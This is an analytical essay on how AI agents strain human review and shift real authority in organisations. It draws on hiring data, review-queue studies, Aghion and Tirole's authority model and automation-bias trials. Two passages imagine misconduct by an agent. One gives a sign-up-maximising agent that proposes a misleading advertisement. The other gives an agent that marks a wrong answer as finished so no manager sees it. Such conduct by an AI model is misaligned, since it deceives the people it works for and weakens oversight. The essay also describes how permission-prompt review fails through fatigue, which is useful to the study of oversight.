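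In the coding sessions Anthropic analyzed, people made on average about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users kept over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. This difference would fit with human decisions slowing agents down. However, people may simply hand over the planning on tasks that suit it, and twice as many actions doesn't mean twice as much useful work.

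The same data suggest that an hour of attention produces more when the person knows the subject. A typical instruction from a novice set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to succeed with firm evidence, such as passing tests. So a company can get more from its agents without adding human attention, though it then has more output to check. These data also come from a vendor, and a Claude model classified the transcripts.

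To find out how much output a company loses, a study would have to look for work that people wanted and got late, or never got, because nobody had made a decision. One could estimate this by adding up, for every finished piece of work,

value lost per day of delay × days spent waiting for a decision.

Suppose the invoicing company for dentists has a bug that costs it $300 a day, and an agent's repair waits two days for approval. The company loses $600 during the wait. A new help page that nobody urgently needs might wait two weeks and cost nothing, although it adds seven times as much to the total waiting time. If the losses from these delays exceed another reviewer's salary, the company should probably hire one.

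An experiment would be more convincing. A company could give some teams, chosen at random, an extra person who only answers agents' questions and judges their results, and give other teams an extra person to use as they liked. If the first group delivered more work that customers used, a lack of human attention to agents had been limiting its output. If not, the agents' long waits had little effect on output. Anthropic might already be able to run a rougher version using its logs and calendars, by comparing weeks when reviewers were on vacation with weeks when they weren't.

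Until someone does this, the best evidence for a bottleneck is employees' behavior. They build assistants to screen requests and complain that agents compete for their attention, which they would be unlikely to do if they had attention to spare. Commits per engineer still rose fivefold under these conditions. Limited attention probably keeps output below what the agents could produce, but nobody has measured by how much.

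Anthropic also has a reason to like the conclusion that agents could do even more if people kept up, because it sells agents. According to Bot Mutiny, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditors had assessed it. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time. But the study also draws attention to the decline in junior hiring, which a simple advertisement would hardly have done.

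### Hiring for judgment

Juniors made up 27 percent of Anthropic's new technical employees in early 2025 and 9 percent in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. These are shares of a growing total, and if technical hiring had tripled, the company would have hired as many juniors as before. But it has posted far fewer junior openings since December 2025, so the number of juniors hired has probably dropped too. In other departments, juniors still make up about a quarter of hires.

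In the April survey, about one in three machine-learning managers and one in five managers of software engineers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. One interviewee said that the improvement AI brought for performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for."

Wilmers and colleagues used software to classify interview scorecard comments on thousands of candidates since 2024, which gives a sense of what managers look for now. In technical interviews, comments on autonomy and judgment grew the most, and domain expertise became a smaller part of the assessment. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5 to 15 percent in technical interviews and from about 7 to 28 percent in other interviews.

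Hochstein offers a plausible explanation. Junior engineers usually carry out well-defined tasks, which agents can now do, but companies don't yet trust agents to replace a senior engineer's judgment. The company therefore needs fewer people for execution and wants people who can decide. The scorecards only show what interviewers believe they need, though. Hochstein suspects that Anthropic doesn't test judgment in a separate interview but infers it from the usual coding and design exercises.

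The firms' lower interest in domain expertise seems to conflict with the coding study, where people who knew their subject succeeded more often. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, with little more from intermediate to expert. Someone who knows several fields reasonably well could therefore be more useful than a deep specialist. One hiring manager told the researchers that team members should be "fungible across domains".

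Anthropic has 17 engineers for every product manager, and the ratio is rising. If choosing what to build were the main limit, one would expect the company to hire more product managers, and Hochstein was surprised that it hadn't. Perhaps the engineers now make those choices themselves.

Research outside Anthropic has also found less junior hiring. Dominguez cites Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below that of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap came from fewer hires rather than more layoffs. But Bot Mutiny reports that Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University has found that job markets exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Even if AI did cause the decline, it may have done so by making execution cheaper, so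 the decline doesn't prove that companies are short of attention. It could still leave fewer people able to supervise agents later.

### Other companies and their review queues

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that layoffs were rare but hiring had slowed. Interviewees said that companies often got the most out of AI when they changed people's jobs and the workplace to suit it. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* that one approach was to shift people's jobs toward tasks that AI can't yet do.

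If reorganizing often helps more than giving everyone an agent without changing their jobs, then something other than execution was holding these companies back. It could have been scarce judgment, but it could equally have been an unnecessary form or two departments that never talked to each other. The companies are also Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't measure how much any change was worth. Cawley adds that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Those workers might keep agents running just to look busy, which would make agent hours an even worse measure of useful work.

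Software teams offer better evidence because they record when someone proposes a code change and when a colleague approves it. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analyzed records from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more proposed changes, but review time rose 91 percent. In a steady queue, the average number of items waiting equals the number arriving per day times the average number of days each one stays. With nearly twice as many changes, each in review nearly twice as long, a team would have almost four times as many under review at a time.

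Review clearly slowed these teams down, but they still merged almost twice as many changes. The modest rise in completed tasks is more worrying. The teams may have split their work into more pieces, or written a lot of code that didn't complete any task. Faros AI found no significant link between AI use and better results for whole companies, though it sells a product to companies worried about this problem.

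*AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden* (Xu, Medappa, Tunc and colleagues, 2025), an academic study of open-source projects, found that the extra checking falls on experienced core developers. After the coding assistant GitHub Copilot arrived, less experienced contributors produced more code, and that code needed more rework. The core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less original code. A project's total output can therefore rise while its most experienced developers get less of their own work done.

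Faster output may not last either. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters sped up a great deal at first, but the gain soon faded, while warnings from code-checking software and code complexity stayed higher. The researchers concluded that these problems were a major cause of the later slowdown. If so, skipping decisions when accepting code can create extra work months later, which a count of commits in the first few weeks would miss.

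All these studies cover tools from 2025 or earlier. Agents have improved greatly since then and now do some of the reviewing, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. DORA, a Google research group that surveys software teams, found in 2024 that teams using more AI delivered software slightly more slowly. In 2025 it found that they delivered faster, though their releases were still less stable. Google also sells coding tools, but the change suggests that teams can learn to handle more output.

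### Software flaws that wait for a repair

A backlog can also burden people who never chose to use an agent. AI has become very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI found in other people's programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix.

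A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the flaw, judge how dangerous it is, and write or approve a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. An agent that needs an answer before it continues can't add to the queue while it waits, but an agent that looks for flaws can report one and go straight on to the next program, so the queue of reports can keep growing.

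The 4 percent probably overstates the problem. Some reports may be recent, some flaws may be too minor to repair, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. Repair is also partly execution, so if agents write most of the repairs, maintainers will mainly have to decide whether to accept them. It would help to know how long each report waits for a person's first verdict and how long the repair takes after that, because only the first delay clearly results from a shortage of human decisions.

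### How far this extends to ordinary firms

In all these cases, AI has reduced the effort needed to produce work more than the effort needed to judge it. The problem seems worst where one person starts the agents and another has to deal with the results. Anthropic's engineers can open fewer sessions when they fall behind, but a core developer can't stop strangers from proposing code, and a maintainer can't stop a company from finding flaws. Companies could therefore avoid some backlogs by making whoever starts an agent responsible for checking its work, even if nobody had more time for checking.

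Most companies are in a very different position from Anthropic. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do 75 percent of their work in four years, a view that only 28 percent of ordinary American workers share. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Scarce attention is not a good explanation for the other 63 percent, many of which may use AI too little for it to affect profits, use it for work that was never very valuable, or pass the savings on to customers.

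If a company's agents send five requests an hour to someone who can settle ten, approvals are not much of a bottleneck. They may quickly become one if the agents become useful enough to send nine. Until then, the company probably has more to gain from finding work worth giving to agents than from speeding up approvals.

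## Formal and real authority: who decides when the machine has the information

A manager who can't keep up with requests from agents can clear the queue by approving whatever arrives. The manager keeps the right to refuse, but the agents' proposals then largely determine what the company does. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their example, shareholders have little control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve the divisions' projects with little scrutiny. Similarly, a president really controls few of the executive branch's decisions.

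### Why an uninformed superior agrees

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that the superior would rather do nothing than pick blindly. The superior's investigation succeeds with probability E and the subordinate's with probability e. A superior who succeeds picks the best project, which is worth B to them. If only the subordinate succeeds, the subordinate proposes its own favorite, which is worth α × B to the superior on average. The number α is above 0 and at most 1, and it measures how well their interests match. The superior can therefore expect

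E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of investigating.

Suppose the best project is worth $10,000 to the superior and the subordinate's favorite is worth $7,000 on average, so α is 0.7. A superior who has learned nothing can refuse and get nothing, pick blindly and probably lose money, or agree and get $7,000 on average. The superior does best by agreeing, even though the subordinate may have picked the project for selfish reasons. This gives the subordinate real authority, although the superior keeps the formal authority to refuse.

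Overload makes this happen more often. Suppose a director works eight hours a day and needs an hour to study a proposal. The director can decide all the proposals if eight arrive each day, but if 80 arrive, the director still decides only eight and can do no better than agree to the other 72. With the values above, and subordinates who always know their projects, the company earns $80,000 a day from eight proposals and $584,000 from 80. The director now controls a tenth of the decisions, but the company earns about seven times as much. It would earn $216,000 more if the director could study everything, but it would lose $504,000 by going back to eight proposals. This is probably why many organizations put up with overload.

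Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a project earns $1,000 a day if the superior investigates before choosing it and an average of $700 a day if the superior agrees without investigating, and that investigating takes one day. If the opportunity lasts ten days, investigating first earns $9,000 and agreeing at once earns $7,000. If it lasts only three days, investigating earns $2,000 and agreeing earns $2,100.

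A superior also has less reason to investigate when the subordinate is good at the job. In the model, being informed is worth (1 − α × e) × B more to the superior than being uninformed. The difference is $6,500 if the subordinate's investigations succeed half the time, but only $3,000 if they always succeed. A more capable agent can therefore gain real authority even over a manager who has time to investigate.

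Formal authority still has some value to an uninformed superior. Aghion and Tirole note that if some possible projects would lose money, the superior can refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate proves it won't. But this works only if the superior can easily check the proof, as with a signed quote from a supplier.

### When the subordinate is an AI

Human subordinates in the model investigate for benefits such as perks, new skills or a chance to show their ability. If the boss overrules them too often, they stop trying. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because they can't interfere much and subordinates then show more initiative. An AI agent has no career at stake, and it will presumably search just as thoroughly if its manager rejects nine proposals out of ten. A manager who has time to study agents' proposals can therefore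 overrule them without reducing their effort, which removes one of the best arguments for giving up control.

It's less clear that AI removes the conflict of interest. Dixon (2020), in *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, argues that robots don't need the kind of monitoring that people do because they have no self-interest. That is reasonable for a welding robot. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority matters whenever the subordinate proposes something other than what an informed superior would choose, even if the subordinate isn't selfish. An agent told to maximize sign-ups may propose a misleading advertisement that its manager would have rejected. Aghion and Tirole mention that employers can better align interests through recruitment, training and rules. With AI, the developer does most of the training while the company writes the instructions, and a new version of the model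 can change α without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

AI subordinates also differ from human ones in that they can be copies of one model and share its flaws. Aghion and Tirole assume that the tasks of a superior's many subordinates are independent. If each of the 72 proposals that the director didn't study has a separate 1 percent chance of failing badly, there is less than one failure a day on average, and all 72 will practically never fail together. If copies of one model wrote them all and share a flaw, there could be a 1 percent chance that all 72 fail on the same day. The average number of failures is the same, but the company may not survive the bad day. A director with human subordinates can also compare the sales manager's enthusiasm with the finance manager's doubts, but the comparison is less useful if the same model writes both reports.

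### Who handles the exceptions?

Not every decision needs to reach the top. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but it is on exceptions". Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, turned this idea into a model in which workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists who know more. This saves the specialists' time, the scarcest resource in the firm.

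Suppose each worker handles 20 cases a day and has to pass four of them up. A manager needs half an hour for each, so they can answer 16 a day and supervise four workers. AI could change this in opposite directions:

| | Cases per worker | Cases passed up to a manager | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| AI does the easiest half of cases | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| AI answers three quarters of workers' questions | 20 | 1 | 16 |

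In the second row, workers get through twice as many cases because they only work on the harder ones, so they send managers twice as many questions. Managers become the bottleneck, and each can supervise fewer people. In the third row, AI takes over most of the exceptions and the company needs fewer managers. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a formal model. As AI automates more of the workers' tasks, the number of workers per manager first falls and then rises, and under some conditions the hierarchy is reduced to a single layer of workers who can solve everything with AI.

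*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares AI that works on its own with AI that can only advise people. In its model, autonomous AI leads to higher output but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only advises benefits the least knowledgeable. A rule that keeps people in charge of every task may therefore help less knowledgeable workers but reduce total output.

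Garicano's hierarchy also depends on workers recognizing which problems they can't solve. If an agent gives a wrong answer to an unusual case and marks it as finished, the case never reaches the manager, who may take the short queue as a good sign. It may also be unclear who should be above whom. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the usual assumption that one can rank everyone's knowledge on a single scale. An agent may know more contract law than its manager and much less about the customer. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone, but neither knows more overall, so neither is the obvious one to receive the other's hard cases.

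### Robots and the number of managers

The evidence on real hierarchies mostly comes from older technologies. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) examines what happened to managers when Canadian businesses bought robots. Canada imports nearly all its robots, so the study used customs records to identify buyers and combined them with a government survey of 3,981 workplaces between 2001 and 2006. According to Dixon, workplaces with robots had 53 managers in 2006 for every 100 they had in 2001, compared with 95 at other workplaces. Total employment rose at firms that adopted robots, so shrinking firms don't explain the drop in managers. The remaining managers supervised more people.

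Managers also lost some of their authority. Decisions about training moved down to ordinary employees, and the choice of production technology moved up to owners or headquarters. Firms weren't randomly assigned robots, but the decline in managers also appeared when Dixon compared adopters with similar businesses without robots. Robots probably reduce the need for managers because they make fewer mistakes, which leaves less to supervise. That may not apply to AI agents whose work is hard to check.

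*Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies* (Pieri, Tariq and Vatiero, 2026) uses data on Italian firms from 2014 to 2021. Firms that invested in technologies such as connected devices and data analytics added layers of management, and the number of subordinates per supervisor fell. Robots raised that number only in combination with these technologies. They also made firms more likely to add middle managers and to remove a layer at the top. The data predate generative AI, but they're a good reason to doubt simple predictions that AI will flatten companies.

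### What happens when managers overrule the machine

Real managers may overrule advice without knowing better, which superiors in Aghion and Tirole's model never do. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, so the study could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer, which matters because the median worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which are spent in paid training.

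The researchers then studied 445 managers who hired 91,000 people after the test arrived. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating and passed over someone with a higher one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6 to 7 percent sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something in an interview that the test missed, those with more exceptions should have made better hires. Some managers hired a red applicant first and a passed-over green or yellow one in a later month, and the passed-over applicants stayed 12 to 14 percent longer. Exceptions didn't lead to noticeably higher output per hour either.

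These managers kept real authority, and their firms would probably have done better if the managers had used it less. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' private impressions may be more useful in complex jobs, or where managers work with the people they hire.

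An experiment in China supports that warning. In *The Value of Delegation in Hiring*, Wu and Liu worked for 12 months with a company of 111 stores, moving recruitment from headquarters to store managers. Workers' productivity rose on average but also varied more. A store manager knows the store and has to live with a bad hire, whereas the managers in the testing study generally didn't supervise the people they chose. In both studies, results seem to have improved when more of the decision went to whoever had the better information.

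Authority can shift even when the information stays the same. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a study published in July 2026 by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group. In a randomized experiment, they gave managers identical work under different labels, such as "AI tool" or "AI employee". Managers reviewed the work less carefully when they thought of the AI as an employee. This is hard to explain with Aghion and Tirole's model, because managers learn nothing new about the work from a job title. Companies that put agents on the organization chart may give away more authority than they intended.

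### Choosing from a list that AI has made

AI can also shape a decision without recommending anything, by choosing what the person sees. Aghion and Tirole's model already includes this, since the subordinate selects which of its findings to pass on.

Suppose an AI system cuts 1,000 job applicants down to five and a recruiter picks one. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. The AI supplies 7.6 of them and the recruiter 2.3, so the recruiter does less than a quarter of the narrowing. Bits don't measure importance, and the last choice may matter most if the five are very different, but the recruiter can only choose from the applicants the AI kept.

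A filter can even determine the result completely. If a purchasing director always chooses the cheapest supplier on a list, and the list omits the five cheapest, the director will choose the sixth cheapest, although every listed price is correct and the director makes the right choice from the list.

In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to either a structured video interview with AI or ordinary résumé screening. People conducted the final interview in both groups. Of the candidates who reached it, 54 percent passed after AI screening and 34 percent after résumé screening. The difference has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to zero or as large as 40 points. The AI also tended to select younger applicants with fewer credentials, so although people kept the final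 say, they interviewed a different group of candidates.

Another experiment replaced human interviewers with an AI voice agent but left the hiring decision to recruiters. In Poets & Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, its co-author Brian Jabarian described gains of 12 to 18 percent. Letting AI shape the choice can therefore improve the outcome, but it can also make it worse. Wilson, Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that biased recommendations from language models alter people's hiring decisions.

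The person who makes the final choice usually still has to answer for it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), based on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, describes employees who have to defend AI decisions they didn't make and often don't fully understand. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader proposes that companies record what a system ranked, filtered or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. This is sensible, but it only helps if someone reviews what the system removed.

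Aghion and Tirole suggest that we can also find out who has real authority by seeing whom people try to please. If applicants write their résumés for the screening software rather than the recruiter, the software probably has real authority.

### Ministers, judges and boards

Formal and real authority are harder to tell apart when the superior's wishes influence what the subordinate proposes. A minister may approve 100 out of 100 drafts from civil servants who know far more about the subject. The civil servants may be deciding everything, or they may have dropped every idea they knew the minister would reject, which would give the minister a lot of control without studying a single draft. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates misses this self-censorship. It's more informative to ask whether the drafts would change to match if the minister wanted something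 else. If they would, the minister has more real authority than the 100 approvals suggest. Managers can test this with AI agents by changing the instructions and checking whether the proposals change as intended.

A judge who sees a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant is in a different position, because the score is only a prediction. If the score gives a 20 percent risk of a new crime, a judge who detains people above 10 percent and a judge who detains them above 30 percent will reach opposite decisions. Both have real authority. But if the software displays only the words "high risk", whoever set the cutoff has already made part of the decision. So have the people who chose which crimes the score should predict. Aghion and Tirole's model has only a superior and a subordinate, so it leaves out the tool's designers.

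Judges might still make better decisions if they relied more on such scores. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms outperform judges in deciding whom to detain before trial. But someone must decide how much detention is justified to prevent a given amount of crime before anyone can say that an algorithm performs better, and the algorithm can't make that decision.

A board of directors is unlikely to know the company as well as its chief executive does, but it can leave most decisions to the chief executive and step in when the results are bad. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Its weakness is the cost of stepping in. If replacing a chief executive costs $2 million in severance and disruption, a rational board will tolerate any smaller loss. The same applies to a company that could switch to another AI system. As more departments build their work around the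 current system, switching becomes more expensive, and the company has to tolerate larger faults even though it keeps its formal authority.

### When is it sound to follow a better-informed adviser?

Giving up real authority can be a good decision. Most people follow their doctor's advice without studying medicine, and few would call this a loss of control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the adviser always knows the facts, a director who agrees without investigating loses (1 − α) × B on average. With α at 0.99 and a best project worth $10,000, that is $100. If investigating would take an hour of the director's time, worth $150, the director should agree. With α at 0.7, the average loss is $3,000. An overloaded director may still have to agree, but would investigate if there were time.

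This suggests that delegation is sound if the superior would approve a proposal without reviewing it even on a day with nothing else to do. If the superior skips the review only because 72 other proposals are waiting, the organization has lost something, even if approving without review was the best option available.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh their own effort against their own rewards when deciding how much to hand to AI and how much to check. These workers can delegate more than is good for their employer without making any psychological mistake. Tiny differences in how well people check can also lead to very different behavior, so one employee may verify carefully while a colleague with almost the same ability hardly verifies at all.

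The test also requires the superior to know α, which a director who never studies a proposal can't learn. The director can estimate it from the eight proposals they have time to study each day, if they pick them at random rather than from those the agents flag. After 20 working days, the director will have studied 160 and will know roughly how often they would have chosen differently. But this sample reveals common disagreements much better than rare disasters. If none of the 160 was disastrous, the director can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of all proposals are. With 72 unexamined proposals a day, that could still mean more than one disaster every day.

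## Rubber-stamping: approval that examines nothing

Rubber-stamping a proposal means approving it when you would have approved a bad one in much the same way. The overloaded director who agrees to 72 unread proposals a day is doing this. Speed alone doesn't show whether an approval is a rubber stamp. An experienced pharmacist may glance at a prescription for two seconds and still notice a tenfold overdose, and a committee may discuss a budget for an hour without opening the spreadsheet that contains the mistake.

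Rubber-stamping also comes in degrees, which one can measure by comparing how often a reviewer refuses bad proposals with how often they refuse good ones. If the two rates are equal, an approval does not indicate whether a proposal is good. This is true even of a reviewer who refuses one proposal in twenty at random, although that reviewer would look stricter than most.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

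Suppose agents send 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful reviewer stops 90 percent of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 1 percent of the harmless ones. An inattentive reviewer also stops 1 percent of the harmless requests, but only 13.6 percent of the harmful ones.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Harmless requests stopped, out of 990 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
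| Share of all requests approved | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Approved requests that are harmful | 1 in 981 | 1 in 114 |

Only one request in 100 is harmful, so nearly all deserve approval, and the two reviewers' approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. But the careful reviewer cuts the harmful share of approved requests to about one in 1,000, while the inattentive reviewer barely reduces it.

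A company can tell the two reviewers apart by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The careful reviewer would catch about nine out of ten, and the inattentive one would catch one or two. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. This is weaker evidence, since people also get faster as they learn a job. Mitchell and colleagues warn that both methods are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

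Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful request if it doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports about agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the user saw a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Because the sample includes only incidents, it doesn't show how often approval fails in general.

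### The dangerous command that most testers approved

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people handle these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

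Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

We can't tell how much of this was rubber-stamping without also knowing how often the testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. In real use, people refuse about 3 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so some of them were reading. But after 50 requests, they refused the dangerous command only 5 percent of the time, close to the 3 percent assumed for harmless ones, so their approval would have been almost no evidence that a command was safe.

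The decline during a session may partly reflect which testers reached the later requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 requests or whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who approve without reading probably get through more requests, so the late cases may have included more people who hadn't been reading from the start.

The test setting could have biased the result either way. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being watched usually try harder. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The software developer Simon Willison doubts some of the company's other security claims but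 accepts this one. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, calls confirmation fatigue real and thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't keep them safe.

In real use, people approve 97 percent of single permission requests. Anthropic thinks this suggests many users click by reflex, but it also says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Either reviewer in the table could produce this approval rate. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and those users know they aren't checking anything.

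Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They clearly pay more attention to plans, perhaps because plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language. It is less clear that they are catching bad plans. A user may reject a plan because it made them realize their instructions were incomplete, or because they changed their mind about what they want. Nobody planted bad plans to test whether users reject them more often than good ones. The rejection rate alone doesn't show that users examine the plans they approve, since someone could reject 39 percent at random and rubber-stamp the rest.

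### Rare dangers and long sessions

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research showing that people watching for rare signals miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Operators also check machines less when the machines are very reliable.

Some rubber-stamping comes from reviewers sensibly learning that most warnings are false alarms. Suppose a warning sign, such as a command that deletes files, appears in 90 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, there are about 55 false alarms for every real one. A reviewer who investigates every alarm will probably start to ignore the sign long before a real one appears.

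A better agent's remaining mistakes are therefore harder to catch, but the agent may still be safer overall. If harmful requests fall from ten to one per 1,000, and the reviewer catches 30 percent of them instead of 60, the number that get through falls from 4 to 0.7.

Fatigue is a separate cause, because a tired reviewer can miss bad requests even when they are common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic's result could have several of these causes. A tester who had answered 50 requests was presumably more tired than at the start, but had also seen dozens of harmless commands in a row. Giving some testers a break would help separate the two causes, because rest should help tired testers catch more but shouldn't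 do much for those who have learned to expect harmless commands.

### Automation bias

Even a rested person may trust a machine too much on the first decision of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

A randomized trial in Pakistan tested this on doctors in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations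 for three of the six patients. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. The physicians with flawed recommendations got bad advice on three cases and also missed the good advice the others received, so some of the 14 points may come from not having that help.

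*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this problem because its pathologists gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), they gave up a correct judgment after wrong advice from the AI. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it apparently made the resulting errors larger. Forming an opinion first may have partly protected these experts, but people who approve an agent's requests seldom do that.

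The effect can be much larger when people have come to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Real products would hopefully be wrong less often, but rarer errors would also be harder to notice.

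People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. It found automation bias in 9 percent of the public and 3.9 percent of the cadets. But it tested for that bias only by checking whether people followed a wrong recommendation, not whether they overlooked a problem the system failed to mention, which is often what goes wrong when someone approves an agent's work.

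Doctors in a real clinic may also behave differently from doctors in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. It found no detectable difference in how they took histories, diagnosed patients or planned treatment, so the physicians with the chatbot apparently weren't copying its assessments.

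People probably defer to a machine more when disagreeing takes more work. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Approving an agent's request usually takes one keystroke, while refusing it may mean explaining what to do instead. Better information can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, those who saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

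### Quotas and blame

Even a rested, alert reviewer who distrusts the machine can rubber-stamp its work for lack of time. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed claims for the American health insurer Cigna for 15 years, told Rucker and Armstrong, in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that her bosses cared more about speed than being right. When a nurse recommended refusing to pay for a patient's care, Day read the patient's records and the medical research, while some of her colleagues kept up the pace by pasting in the nurse's wording, according to an extract from the story on beSpacific.

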